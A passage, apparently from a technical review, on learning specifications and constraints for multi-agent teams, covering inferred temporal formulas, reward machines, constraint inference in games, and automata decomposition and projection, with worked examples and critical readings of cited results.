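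The first two formulas give tighter timing than the third, and they did worse on new data, so some of that timing was probably accidental. (Xu and Julius also list a formula as 100% accurate on the inference data although their counts for it, 75 out of 89, give 84%.)

The percentages overstate the evidence for the formulas that held up. The third formula applied at 42 separate seconds of the validation data and held at all of them. But the inner formula counts a player as running back for about 12 seconds after each run begins, so those 42 seconds probably come from no more than three or four retreats. Xu and Julius also don't calculate how often at least two of players 6, 7 and 8 run back in an arbitrary 34-second window. If they usually do, we learn little from the formula about players 13 and 16. The random-satisfaction probability is used to detect such formulas, but Xu and Julius's method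 has no equivalent.

Even a reliable formula of this kind only describes what the team did, so we can't tell from it what the team was supposed to do. The formulas leave out the ball and the opponents, so the players may all have been reacting to a lost ball rather than to one another. The method also infers one inner formula at a time and applies it to every agent, so it could not learn the door rule of the parcel task, in which A and B do different things and one has to wait for the other.

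### Twenty-four air battles

Shah and colleagues applied their template method to large-force exercises, which are simulated air battles for training combat pilots. In each of 24 computer-simulated runs, 18 friendly aircraft faced a varying number of enemy aircraft and ground defences. No central program directed the friendly aircraft, which had fixed roles: eight were escorts, eight attacked the ground defences, and two strike aircraft carried the weapons for the assigned target.

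An expert acting as mission commander then judged each run on three objectives:

- gain and keep air superiority
- destroy the target within a set time window
- lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft.

With experts' help, the researchers had reduced each run to eleven propositions about the battle as a whole, such as "half of the enemy aircraft are down" and "a strike aircraft has come under fire", so the program did not have to work through the movements of up to 36 aircraft. None of the propositions identifies a particular escort, so the escorts are interchangeable before inference begins. Using these propositions makes the inference much easier, but it means people had already decided which details of the teamwork could matter.

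Shah and colleagues compared the inferred formulas with neural networks trained on the expert's labels. They used 18 runs for learning and the other six for testing, rotating the runs so that each was tested once. The table gives average F1 scores, which here combine performance on achieved and failed objectives.

| Method | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred formulas, prior over separate sequences | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
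| Inferred formulas, prior over branching orders | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent networks (an older type) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The transformer matched the expert more closely than the inferred formulas did on two of the three objectives. There were only 24 runs, so the gaps on the target and on losses amount to about one run each, but the transformer's lead on air superiority is larger. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inferred formulas match the expert better than supervised learning does. They had drawn the same conclusion in an earlier version, which compared their method only with recurrent networks, and the results in that version supported it.

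The formulas have a clearer advantage when the program learns from successes alone, as is usual with demonstrations. In this test, the transformer labelled every run a success and so detected no failures. The formulas detected 63% of failures on air superiority, 100% on the target and 63% on losses. Their F1 score for air superiority was still slightly lower than the transformer's, at 0.44 against 0.50.

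### Clauses that nobody needed

The researchers also ran the program on all 24 runs to see which formulas it would choose. The formulas had F1 scores of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96, but these scores measure how well the formulas fit the same runs the program used to choose them.

The formula for losses shows how accidental features of teamwork get into a specification. The objective as worded requires only that friendly losses stay within 25%. The inferred formula also requires that the strike aircraft never come under fire, that they release their weapons, and that the team shoots down 75% of the enemy aircraft. A team that turned back at once without losses would meet the objective but not satisfy the formula. Shah and colleagues explain that the program included the unnecessary attack requirements because they often held in runs that met the objective. The formula for destroying the target requires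 the team to shoot down every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues also consider unnecessary.

Labelled failures did not prevent this, partly because the method's likelihood favours formulas with more clauses. One successful run that breaks a formula offsets only about four that satisfy it, so a long formula can be selected even if it misclassifies a run. If the expert applied the objective on losses as worded, the single clause would have classified all 24 runs correctly, whereas a score of 0.96 corresponds to about one mistake.

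A commander could still delete the unnecessary clauses. The study tested only whether the formulas matched one expert's judgments of finished runs, not how a team trained on the formulas would fly.

### Learning the task by trial and error

Agents that can practise produce their own varied runs, including failures. If the environment also rewards success, they can learn which parts of their coordination matter by trying the task without them. Programs that learn reward machines for teams use these runs and rewards.

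In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks* (2023), someone first divides the team's task into parts (a later section explains how), and each agent then learns its own reward machine from traces of its exploration. Neary and colleagues instead started with a finished reward machine for the whole team.

The parcel task shows how such learning can work. Suppose B explores the building and gets a reward of 1 when it completes its part correctly. Its episodes might include these:

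| What happens in B's episode | Reward |
|---|---|
| B gets the parcel although the door never unlocked | 0 |
| The door unlocks | 0 |
| The door unlocks, then B gets the parcel while A is still on the plate | 1 |
| The door unlocks, A leaves the plate, then B gets the parcel | 1 |

The learner looks for a small machine that outputs the recorded reward in every episode. A machine with a single working state can't do this, because getting the parcel gives a reward of 0 in the first episode and 1 in the third. The machine therefore needs a second state, which B's machine enters when the door unlocks. The last episode shows that A doesn't have to stay on the plate. If B had only seen episodes like the third, a machine that required A to stay would have fitted them equally well. When a new episode contradicts the current machine, the learner can search for another that fits all the episodes so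 far.

The machine's state also helps an agent that can't see everything. If B can't see the plate from the corridor, its machine can still record that the door has unlocked.

Learning one machine for each agent keeps the search small, because a single machine for the whole team grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose three agents each have three steps to complete, independently of the others. Each agent needs a machine with four states, for a total of twelve. A single machine for the team needs a state for every combination of the agents' progress, or 4³ = 64.

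Another way to keep machines small is to make their conditions more general. In *FORM*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2025) write the conditions in first-order logic, which can refer to every plate in a building without listing them. They report learning such machines for tasks on which ordinary reward-machine learning fails. Having several agents learn policies for one shared machine also sped up learning and made the results easier to transfer to other tasks.

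Some methods build a team's reward machine without any traces. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione derives it automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a specification written in a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. This requires the designer to know the specification already.

Learning from exploration requires less of the designer, but it still depends on a reward signal, which somebody has to program into the environment before the agents start. A success condition therefore exists even if nobody has written it as a formula. The learner adds a readable account of the steps that lead to the reward. A designer who has only recordings of A and B has no such signal. If she built one and let the robots explore the real building, they would force the door and collide in the corridor many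 times before they learned not to.

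## What changes when the demonstrating agents have different goals?

Agents that belong to different people may have different goals, and each agent's behavior then depends partly on what the others allow. A program that infers an agent's goal from that agent's trace alone can infer the wrong one, since the agent may have failed only because another blocked it, or kept its distance only because the other would not yield.

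Suppose cars A and B approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. A gets there a moment earlier but stops, B crosses without slowing down, and then A crosses. The table shows two pairs of goals that fit this recording.

| A's goal | B's goal | Why A waits | What A would do if B gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, but only after B | Cross without a collision | Its own rule requires it | Keep waiting |
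| Cross before B, without a collision | Cross without stopping | B would have hit it | Go first |

The trace is a Nash equilibrium with either pair of goals, but A succeeded if its goal was to cross after B and failed if it was to cross before B.

Because of this ambiguity, the score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived for a single demonstrator can favor the wrong goal. Suppose A wants to cross first, but B forces it to wait in eight recordings out of ten. If two cars driving at random would let A go first half the time, A achieves its goal less often than chance. The method excludes such goals, so it rejects the true one. It also rates the opposite goal, "cross after B", as about 7 times as probable as no goal at all.

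A fairer comparison would be with a random driver who faces this particular B. If that driver would cross first only 5% of the time, A's two successes in ten become evidence for "cross first", which is then about 4 times as probable as no goal. This comparison requires knowing how B would respond to moves that A never made, which the recordings don't show.

A robot driving in traffic faces the same ambiguity and has less time to resolve it. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot at an intersection with a driver who may go straight or turn left. When the driver has only just entered the intersection, both goals fit what the robot has seen. A method that returns only the best-fitting goal may return "straight" with too much confidence, and the robot may then drive into the path of a left-turning car. The paper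 instead trains a neural network, with a game solver built into it, to produce a probability distribution over the driver's possible goals. The network can also use camera images, so it can take a turn signal into account before the car has moved much. The paper reports safer decisions than with single estimates, and no loss of efficiency. The inferred goals are quantities such as a destination or a preferred speed, not temporal formulas.

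### Inferring a minimum distance from two swerves

Some requirements are easier to recover than goals. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) infer constraints that involve several agents at once, such as a minimum distance between them. They extend the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Chou and colleagues used for one robot, to games.

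In their game, each agent i chooses its own path to minimise a cost Jᵢ(ξ), where ξ is the whole joint trace. The cost might be the sum of the squares of the agent's steps, which favours short, smooth paths. Each agent must also satisfy three kinds of constraint:

- hᵢ(ξ) = 0, which covers how the agent can move and where it starts and ends
- gᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0, which covers limits the designer already knows
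- cᵢ(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, which is the constraint she wants to learn. She knows its form, such as "stay at least θ metres from the other robot", but not the value of θ.

The recordings are assumed to be local Nash equilibria. "Local" means that the only deviations considered are small changes to an agent's own path that respect its constraints. Every agent then has multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, μᵢ ≥ 0 and νᵢ for which

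∇ᵢJᵢ + λᵢ∇ᵢgᵢ + μᵢ∇ᵢcᵢ(ξ, θ) + νᵢ∇ᵢhᵢ = 0, with λᵢgᵢ = 0 and μᵢcᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0.

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own path. The learner is given the paths and solves for values of θ and the multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every agent in every recording. A planner would instead be given θ and solve for the paths.

For example, suppose robots A and B swap places in two steps. A goes from 2 metres left of a centre point to 2 metres right of it, and B goes the other way. Without the other robot, each would be at the centre halfway through. In the recording, A is half a metre above the centre at that moment and B half a metre below it. Let θ_A and θ_B be the minimum distances that A and B must keep from each other. A's constraint is then θ_A² − d² ≤ 0, where d is the distance between the robots.

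If A is y metres above the centre halfway through, the cost of its path is 8 + 2y². At y = 0.5, this cost rises at a rate of 2 as A moves up, while θ_A² − d² falls at a rate of 2. A's equation is therefore 2 − 2μ_A = 0, which gives μ_A = 1. Since μ_A is not zero, the constraint must hold with equality, so θ_A equals the recorded distance of 1 metre. B's equation gives θ_B = 1 in the same way.

Now suppose B drives straight through the centre and A swerves by a full metre. A's equation becomes 4 − 2μ_A = 0, so θ_A is again 1. But B's path already minimises its objective, so μ_B = 0 and θ_B can be anything from 0 to 1. B may need no distance, or it may need a metre and have relied on A to provide it.

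### What goes wrong one agent at a time

A program that analyzed only A's path in the first recording would find a bend in the middle of an empty floor. It might infer an obstacle there, until another recording showed a robot driving through the same spot.

Treating B as a moving obstacle solves only part of the problem. A's equation stays the same, because B's path is already fixed in it. But if the program gives B no constraint of its own, no term in B's equation offsets the penalty for swerving, and the program rates B's driving as bad.

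Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure with three simulated quadcopters. They applied an existing single-agent method to the recordings, treating two of the aircraft as unconstrained moving obstacles. The method failed to recover the third aircraft's constraint and classified the demonstrations as suboptimal, with an error of 1.8 in the gradient equations, where a perfect fit would give zero. The game method recovered all the constraints exactly.

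Solving the conditions involves either-or choices. For each constraint, either the multiplier or the remaining gap must be zero, and a robot avoiding a box can pass it on any side. Zhang and colleagues represent each choice by a variable that is 0 or 1. For many common constraints, this gives a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. With round exclusion zones, solving it took 0.03 seconds for two agents and 6.24 seconds for a hundred. Boxes involve more choices, and solving took 5.37 seconds for just ten agents.

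### Safe under every value that fits

Several values of θ may fit the recordings, so Zhang and colleagues keep them all. They call a joint path guaranteed safe if it satisfies the constraint for every value that fits, and guaranteed unsafe if it violates the constraint for every such value. These labels are provably correct. The demonstrators were at a local equilibrium under the true value, so the true value is among those that fit, and whatever holds for all of them holds for it too.

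Some paths get neither label. Suppose the designer has the recording in which only A swerved, and now pairs B with a robot C that needs no distance. A plan that brings B and C within 0.6 metres of each other is safe if θ_B is 0.5 and unsafe if it is 0.8. A planner that assumes 0.5 might cause a violation, while one that must guarantee safety would keep them a metre apart. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, plans based on a single estimate were unsafe, while plans that allowed for every value that fit the demonstrations were safe.

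More recordings of the same pair may never reveal both agents' constraints. In the paper's example, one agent must stay at least 1 metre from the other, which must stay at least 2 metres away. They never come closer than 2 metres, so the 1-metre rule never affects either agent's path, and a 1.5-metre rule would produce exactly the same equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any constraint that is always looser than the others. This doesn't matter if the designer only wants these two agents to work together, because keeping 2 metres apart satisfies both rules. To learn the looser rule, she would have to record that agent with a less demanding partner.

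The guarantee also requires the designer to know the agents' costs and the form of the constraint. In one test, the learner modeled an elliptical exclusion zone as a set of boxes. Three boxes approximated the ellipse well and explained the demonstration with no leftover error, so a perfect fit doesn't prove that the assumed shape is right.

### From simulation to real robots

In simulation, the method recovered exclusion zones of several shapes, including some that depended on the agents' velocities, as well as rules about staying close or keeping another robot in view. These successes are less surprising because Zhang and colleagues generated the demonstrations by solving the same equations that the method inverts, and they chose situations in which the unknown constraint affected the paths.

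The hardware tests were harder because real robots don't follow an equilibrium exactly. Two ground robots demonstrated round and box-shaped exclusion zones and a line-of-sight rule. The program looked for the values that came closest to satisfying the gradient equations. The recovered constraint was less accurate for the boxes, but the cautious planner still produced safe paths. The proof doesn't cover imperfect recordings, because the true value may not be among those that fit them best.

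Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that learns a penalty instead of a constraint. That method assumes the penalty on each agent grows as the other gets closer, and it infers the penalty's weight. Across 100 simulated demonstrations with different start and goal positions, its plans broke the distance rule 36% of the time, while plans based on the learned constraint never did. The penalty becomes infinite only when the agents are in the same place, so no weight can rule out every position within a fixed radius. A penalty with the right radius built in would presumably do better, but the radius has to be learned from the demonstrations.

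A newer method, from *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), relaxes some of these assumptions, though only for a single agent. It learns how the robot moves from the demonstrations and represents the constraint with a neural network. It searches for small changes to the demonstrated path that would have increased the reward. The expert probably passed up these changes because they were forbidden, so the method uses them as examples of violations. In a game, an agent might instead have passed up a change because its benefit depended on how the other agents reacted.

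### Inferring constraints in order to cooperate

Agents can also infer constraints from each other while they work. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots with safety filters, which adjust a planned action when it would break a safety constraint. If robot A's filter makes it veer away from a hazard that robot B can't see, B can infer the constraint from A's movement. This lets the robots share safety information without an expensive communication channel. They give conditions under which this inference is possible and prove that it converges. They combine it with a planner that each robot runs for itself, and show that this keeps the robots safe if the constraints take effect at a large enough distance. They tested the method in simulation and on four-legged robots.

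Compensation can also hide a constraint when the agents share a goal. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simulated robots that carry an object together, where one robot has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. A helper watches the limited robot work with a demonstrator, then takes the demonstrator's place on a new task with obstacles. If the demonstrator compensates well, the object moves as intended, and the limit is hard to see in the result.

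Their program therefore scores each candidate limit by how well it predicts the actions of both robots. It assumes that each robot tends to choose actions that work well with the other's likely actions, but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the partner pushes forward while the demonstrator pushes hard to the left. If the partner can't push left, it will certainly push forward, but if it can, it might still do so half the time. The partner's action alone therefore favours the limit by a factor of 2. Suppose also that the demonstrator would push hard to the left 80% of the time if the partner had the limit and 20% of the time otherwise. That adds a factor of 4, for a total of 8. (These numbers are invented.)

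The table shows the results after eight demonstrations. The error is the number of mistakes in the inferred constraint, normalised to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Error, watching both robots | Error, watching the partner only | Success with inferred limits | Success with true limits | Success ignoring limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 0.002 | 0.000 | 93% | 96% | 52% |
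| Two fixed robot arms | 0.019 | 0.043 | 85% | 89% | 0% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 0.009 | 0.042 | 63% | 70% | 26% |

Watching both robots clearly helped with the arms. With the rod, it helped only when there were one or two demonstrations; with more, the partner's own actions were enough. The success rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 27 runs, so the results with inferred and true limits differ by only one or two runs per task. Behavioural cloning from the same demonstrations never succeeded on the new tasks.

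The program had several advantages that a real helper would lack. It was given the goals, the physics and a finite list of possible limits, and it could observe everything. It also interpreted the robots' behaviour using the same model that had generated it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge most of these assumptions and describe the work as a first step.

### Different aims, same rules

The problem is easier when agents with different goals don't interact. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) look for rules shared by many experts who each act alone. For example, some drivers want the quickest route and others the most scenic, but all must obey the speed limit. Because no expert blocks or gives way to another, each demonstration can be interpreted separately, but the demonstrations can't reveal rules about how two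 agents must behave towards each other.

Their method, MOCI, receives the traces without labels. It alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each trace and updating each type's preferences and the list of forbidden places. It considers forbidding only places that no expert visited. If the model predicts that 20% of one type's traces will cross a tile, and none do, forbidding the tile makes each of that type's traces 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely. MOCI forbids the tile if the average gain in log-likelihood per trace, over all types of expert, is above a threshold.

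In one test, ten traces came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. MOCI correctly marked the water tiles that neither expert could enter as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither had reason to visit. Across 50 repetitions of such a test, about one in eight of the tiles it marked as forbidden were actually allowed.

On a small grid, MOCI's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume all experts want the same thing. Modelling different aims may not be the reason for MOCI's lower error, because it did almost as well when the researchers restricted it to a single type of expert. Its average error over the 50 repetitions was then 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, a small difference compared with the variation between repetitions. Separating the experts explained their preferences better but made little difference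 to the rules that MOCI found.

### Constraints are only part of a task

All these constraint-inference methods leave most of the specification to the designer or to other methods. In the parcel task, Zhang and colleagues' method suits a rule such as "the robots must never be too close in the corridor", because that rule applies separately at each moment. The method was not built for the door rule, since they leave constraints that extend over time to future work. They also give the learner each agent's destination and cost function, so it doesn't have to infer what the agents are trying to achieve.

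Research on temporal goals in games mostly starts from known goals and analyses the resulting play, rather than inferring goals from play. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), for example, takes players whose goals are written as temporal formulas and checks which properties hold when they play a Nash equilibrium. For many kinds of game and logic, this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow double-exponentially in the worst case. One search of preprints found no methods that infer such goals from equilibrium play, but it could easily have missed some.

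A direct approach would try every combination of goals and check whether the recorded behavior could be an equilibrium for it. If two robots each had 930 candidate formulas, as many as in the recharging experiment, there would be 864,900 pairs, and each pair would need its own equilibrium analysis.

One problem is specific to yes-or-no goals, and even unlimited computing power would not solve it. If B can always stop A from crossing first, A gains nothing by trying, so A can do anything without disturbing the equilibrium. A's recorded behavior then fits every goal that B can prevent. A model in which drivers sometimes make mistakes might narrow down A's possible goals, because if A wanted to go first, it would have a reason to edge forward in case B made a mistake.

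## How are specifications combined and divided among agents?

When one designer controls all the agents, she can build their specification from parts. She might write the corridor rule by hand, infer the door rule from recordings, and then combine the two. Later she may want to split the combined specification so that each robot learns its own part.

### Joining specifications

A specification is a set of traces, so two specifications can be combined with a set operation. A program does this by building the product of their automata, in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton.

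| Combination | Traces that succeed | Pairs of states that accept |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | those in both sets | both automata accept |
| φ or ψ | those in at least one set | at least one accepts |
| φ implies ψ | those in ψ, and all those outside φ | the first rejects or the second accepts |

All three cases have the same pairs and the same moves between them, and differ only in which pairs are accepting. Each automaton needs a move for every input, including moves into a "failed" state. Otherwise an "or" would get stuck as soon as one automaton had no move, even if the other was about to accept.

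The product of two automata with m and n states has up to m × n states, one for each pair. In the parcel task, most combinations merge into "failed", but they don't merge this way when the robots have separate jobs, so ten robots with four stages each need over a million states. A program that only checks finished runs can avoid building the product by running the ten automata separately and comparing their results. A planner that searches for a successful run needs either the product or a method that avoids building it.

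Every trace that the product for "φ and ψ" accepts meets both parts, wherever the parts came from, but there may be no such trace. Suppose a program infers from run 1 alone that B must stay out of the corridor until A enters it, and from run 2 alone that A must stay out until B enters. The robots can satisfy both rules only by entering at the same moment, which the corridor rule forbids, so no trace satisfies all three rules. If the designer joined the two inferred rules with "or", both runs would pass. To choose the right operator, she has to know whether the recordings show two requirements or two ways of meeting one.

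Even when a successful trace exists, an agent may be unable to produce it. The door rule in its "until" form requires A to press the plate. If A belongs to somebody else and stays in the depot, nothing B does can satisfy the rule. B can satisfy the "release" version on its own by staying out of the doorway.

### Learning a task as several small automata

A program can also look for the parts itself. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) searches for a set of small automata that together fit runs labelled as successes and failures. Every automaton must accept every success, and at least one must reject each failure. In the parcel task, the door automaton would reject run 3, and the corridor automaton would reject a run in which the robots share the corridor.

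Like the merging method of Watanabe and colleagues, the program starts by arranging the runs in a tree. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, then assigns every node a state in each automaton. Nodes with the same state in the door automaton merge there, even if they stay separate in the corridor automaton. The search starts with one state per automaton and adds states one at a time. If a pair of automata with three states each fits the examples, and so does a pair with two and four, the program returns both pairs because neither is smaller in every respect.

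In one example, an agent had to see one colour before another, and a third before a fourth. The program found a small automaton for each of these two orderings, whereas a single automaton for the whole task has nine states. Finding several automata takes longer than finding one. Given ten labelled runs and ten minutes, the program could find up to 11 automata if each ordering involved two symbols, and up to 8 if each involved four.

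Lauffer and colleagues also used their program inside DISS, which generates the labelled runs it needs. On the drying-tile task, it found three automata that together matched the true task exactly, which the single automaton DISS had found earlier did not. The two versions took about the same time. But this was one task with one demonstrator, and the task suits the method because it is a conjunction: reach a charger, avoid lava, and dry off first if wet.

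*Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) made the search much faster by shrinking the tree. The tree has a separate node for every way a run can begin, so it grows quickly. For one set of ten-letter examples, merging nodes with identical continuations reduced it from about 3.4 million nodes to about 444,000. The program does not merge nodes that lead to failures. When the researchers allowed two failed runs to share a node, the solver sometimes returned automata that didn't fit the examples.

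The table shows how many of 1,090 four-symbol test problems each program solved within ten minutes and 15 GB of memory.

| Automata sought | Lauffer and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,058 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 85 | 1,090 |
| 6 | 72 | 1,089 |

The older program mostly ran out of memory. On problems that took both programs at least five seconds, the newer one was between 1.4 and 80 times as fast.

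Both programs must be given the number of automata to look for. Meng and colleagues offer a variant that instead minimises the total number of states and breaks ties in favour of more evenly sized automata. If ten states are needed, it tries five automata with two states each before two with five. The variant solved every problem with two or four symbols in under a second, but timed out on 427 of 1,210 problems with ten symbols.

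The smallest automata that fit the examples may not be the parts a designer has in mind, and not every one describes a job for a single agent. The door automaton, for example, is small but refers to both robots.

### Giving each robot its own part

Neary and colleagues start from a finished reward machine for the whole team and derive a smaller machine for each agent. The designer chooses which events each agent will know about. The program then projects the team's machine onto those events:

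1. It merges any two states that are linked by an event the agent doesn't know about.
2. If the same event now leads from one merged state to two different states, it merges those two as well, and repeats this until no such case remains.
3. A merged state counts as finished if it contains a finished state of the team's machine.

This first version of the parcel task leaves out the corridor rule and uses three events: "press" (A's first press), "through" (B enters the doorway) and "parcel" (B gets the parcel). In the team's machine, "press" leads from "locked" to "open", and "parcel" leads from "open" to "done". The event "through" leads from "locked" to "failed" but changes nothing in "open". No event leads out of "done" or "failed".

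| Robot | Events it knows about | States of its machine | Its part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | press | locked/failed, open/done | Press the plate |
| B | press, through, parcel | locked, open, done, failed | Wait for the press, then fetch the parcel |
| B, without "press" | through, parcel | locked/open/failed, done | Fetch the parcel |

The last row shows what goes wrong if B doesn't know about the press. "Locked" and "open" merge because "press" links them. "Through" then leads from the merged state to both "failed" and "open", so "failed" merges with them too, and the door rule disappears from B's part. Suppose run 3 continues for one more moment and A steps onto the plate. A has pressed and B has the parcel, so both have completed their parts, but the team has failed because B forced the door.

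Neary and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. A program combines the agents' machines into one in which a shared event must move all the machines that know about it at once. The result must be bisimilar to the team's machine, which means that the two can match each other's moves step by step and finish together. If so, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when it completes every agent's part. With "press" in B's set, the combined machine has eight pairs of states, of which the robots can reach four, and these match the four states of the original. (The theorem also states that if the team fails, every agent's part fails, but that can't be right. If A presses and B stays in the depot, A has completed its part.)

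The condition can also fail when every event belongs to at least one agent. Suppose the task is for both robots to finish in the hall or both in the depot, and each robot knows only where it finishes. Each robot's part then allows either place, so A can finish in the hall and B in the depot, and both parts are complete even though the team's task is not. A choice the team must make together can't be divided into separate choices for each robot unless the robots have some way to agree. When the check fails, the designer can let the agents know about more events and repeat the check.

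### Training apart

Once the condition holds, each agent can train alone. In the parcel task, A must learn what to do in 12 situations (six places and two machine states) and B in 24. A single learner controlling both robots would face 144 situations and have to choose a pair of moves in each. While B trains, a program simulates the signal that A has pressed. In Neary and colleagues' experiments, such a signal arrived with probability 0.3 each time an agent was ready for a shared event.

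The researchers tested this on a 10-by-10 grid. When two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, the method learned more than ten times as fast as a single learner controlling both. A hierarchical method, in which agents learn when to switch between ready-made subtasks, did slightly better. With ten agents, the team trained with projected machines still succeeded, while the hierarchical method and ordinary independent learners failed within the allowed training time. In the three-agent buttons task, the team trained with projected machines finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. The researchers couldn't test a single learner there because it would have had to store about two billion values.

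The team's success rate depends on how often its agents fail in the same runs. If ten agents each complete their parts in 95% of runs, the team succeeds in 95% of runs if they always fail together and in 50% if no two ever fail in the same run. Each agent's rate must be measured in runs with the whole team. It may be higher in solo training, where the simulated teammates always do their part eventually.

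Training apart doesn't suit the corridor rule, because a robot that trains alone and sees only its own position can't learn to give way to another. The designer could have B wait in the depot until it knows that A has pressed the plate. B would then reach the store at moment 7, as in run 2, and the corridor would be free as long as A stayed on the plate. But this task is narrower than the original and excludes both demonstrations, since B sets off before the press in each.

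Projection also saves little when agents depend closely on each other. B's machine has as many states as the team's, because every event in the task matters to B. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, Zheng and Yu (2024) point out that in such tasks each agent's machine can grow almost as fast as the team's. They instead assign subtasks to small groups, which can change during an episode. In one of their tasks, three agents must pass through a door that is open only while two of four buttons are held down. Two agents hold buttons while the third goes through, and the third then holds a button on the far side so that another can follow. A higher-level policy chooses the subtasks and assigns them to agents. Zheng and Yu report better results than with projected machines in three settings, but their method requires a person to write the hierarchy of subtasks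 first.

### Learning which division works best

A task may have many divisions that meet the bisimulation condition, and some suit the environment better than others. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* gives an example with three robots. Any two must meet at a headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. One robot could visit both stations, or two robots could take one each. The robots haven't been told that both stations lie in a hazardous area that holds only one robot at a time. If the robot at the yellow station stays there after finishing its part, the robot bound for the red station can't get in.

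The paper's method, LOTaD, learns the division and the behaviour together. It generates the valid divisions, scores them on how few events each agent gets and how evenly the events are shared, and keeps the best ten. Before each training episode, it picks one of the ten, favouring those that have recently earned high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. All the agents share one neural network, so practice at reaching the headquarters under one division also helps under the others.

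To deal with the hazardous area, LOTaD also gives each agent information about the progress of the whole task and a small reward when the team finishes. A robot that has completed its own part then has a reason to move out of the way. Without the information about the whole task, the team largely failed at the repairs.

The researchers tested LOTaD on five tasks for two or three agents, including two in the Overcooked kitchen game. It did better in all five than giving every agent the whole task, and better than choosing one division in advance by the same score. Many divisions tied for the best score, so choosing one in advance was partly luck. Keeping too few candidate divisions risked missing the good ones, while keeping too many slowed learning. The researchers supplied the task itself in every test.

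### Teams that accept new specifications

The teams above learn one task, so a new specification requires new training. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) instead train a team on many random automata and then give it automata it hasn't seen. At the start of an episode, each agent receives an automaton for a task such as "reach token 6 and then token 8", and the team succeeds only if all the agents complete theirs. The agents move through rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on the correct button, so they often have to help each other.

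After every step, a program replaces each automaton with one for the part of the task that remains. For example, once an agent has reached token 6, its automaton becomes "reach token 8", so its policy doesn't have to remember the past. Every agent sees the remaining tasks of all the others.

A reward only for finishing all the tasks was too rare to learn from, so the researchers used reward shaping to credit each agent for completing its own task. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an agent gets 0.99 when it completes its task and loses 0.01 at each later step. No version without reward shaping learned well. The researchers also trained a separate network in advance to turn automata into lists of numbers, such that two automata get the same list only if they describe the same task. This helped teams of four but helped teams of two only a little.

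The training automata had at most five states. On new automata of the same kind, in a layout with buttons and doors, the full method succeeded in 82.5% of episodes with two agents and 74.1% with four. If the agents' failures were independent, each agent would succeed about 91% of the time in the pair and 93% in the team of four, so team size alone could explain the drop.

Success rates were lower with larger automata. When the agents had to visit tokens in order and the automata had up to ten states, success fell to 67% for two agents and 48.5% for four. When there were also tokens to avoid, the team of four succeeded in 29% of episodes.

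The trained networks also estimate how well a team will do, so a program can use them to decide which agent gets which task. In a layout where four agents start in different rooms, this raised the success rate from 76% to 83% on tasks with tokens to avoid. But the program compares every possible assignment, which becomes impractical for large teams.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also assume that once an automaton accepts, nothing that happens later can change that. The corridor rule can't be a task by itself under this assumption, because the robots can always break it later. The designer would have to write something like "fetch the parcel without ever sharing the corridor on the way".

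### Planning without the product

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, let the designer add rules about the team to the agents' individual tasks. Their language has operators for dependencies and for counting, and it can express the whole parcel task:

- `eventually parcel_B`
- `through_B Req press_A`, which means that A must press before B first goes through
- `not Sync[{A, B}, corridor, 2]`, which means that two robots are never in the corridor at the same moment.

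The `Req` formula is the original door rule. A stricter operator, `EachReq`, would require A to press again every time B returned to the doorway. `Async` counts the robots that do something at any time, even if they don't do it simultaneously.

A central planner breaks each formula into sequences of subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid. It then builds a joint plan by random search, so it never has to build the product of all the automata. At each step it advances some of the formulas and rejects the step if its goal includes anything that any formula currently forbids. For example, it may send A to the plate while B avoids the doorway, then send B to the store. The table gives averages over ten trials.

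| Agents | States in the product | Steps explored by the planner | Planning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 10 | over 118,814 | 13 | 8.64 |

A planner that searches the product did equally well with three agents, but with four or more it found no plan within ten minutes. For ten agents, the product was too large to build.

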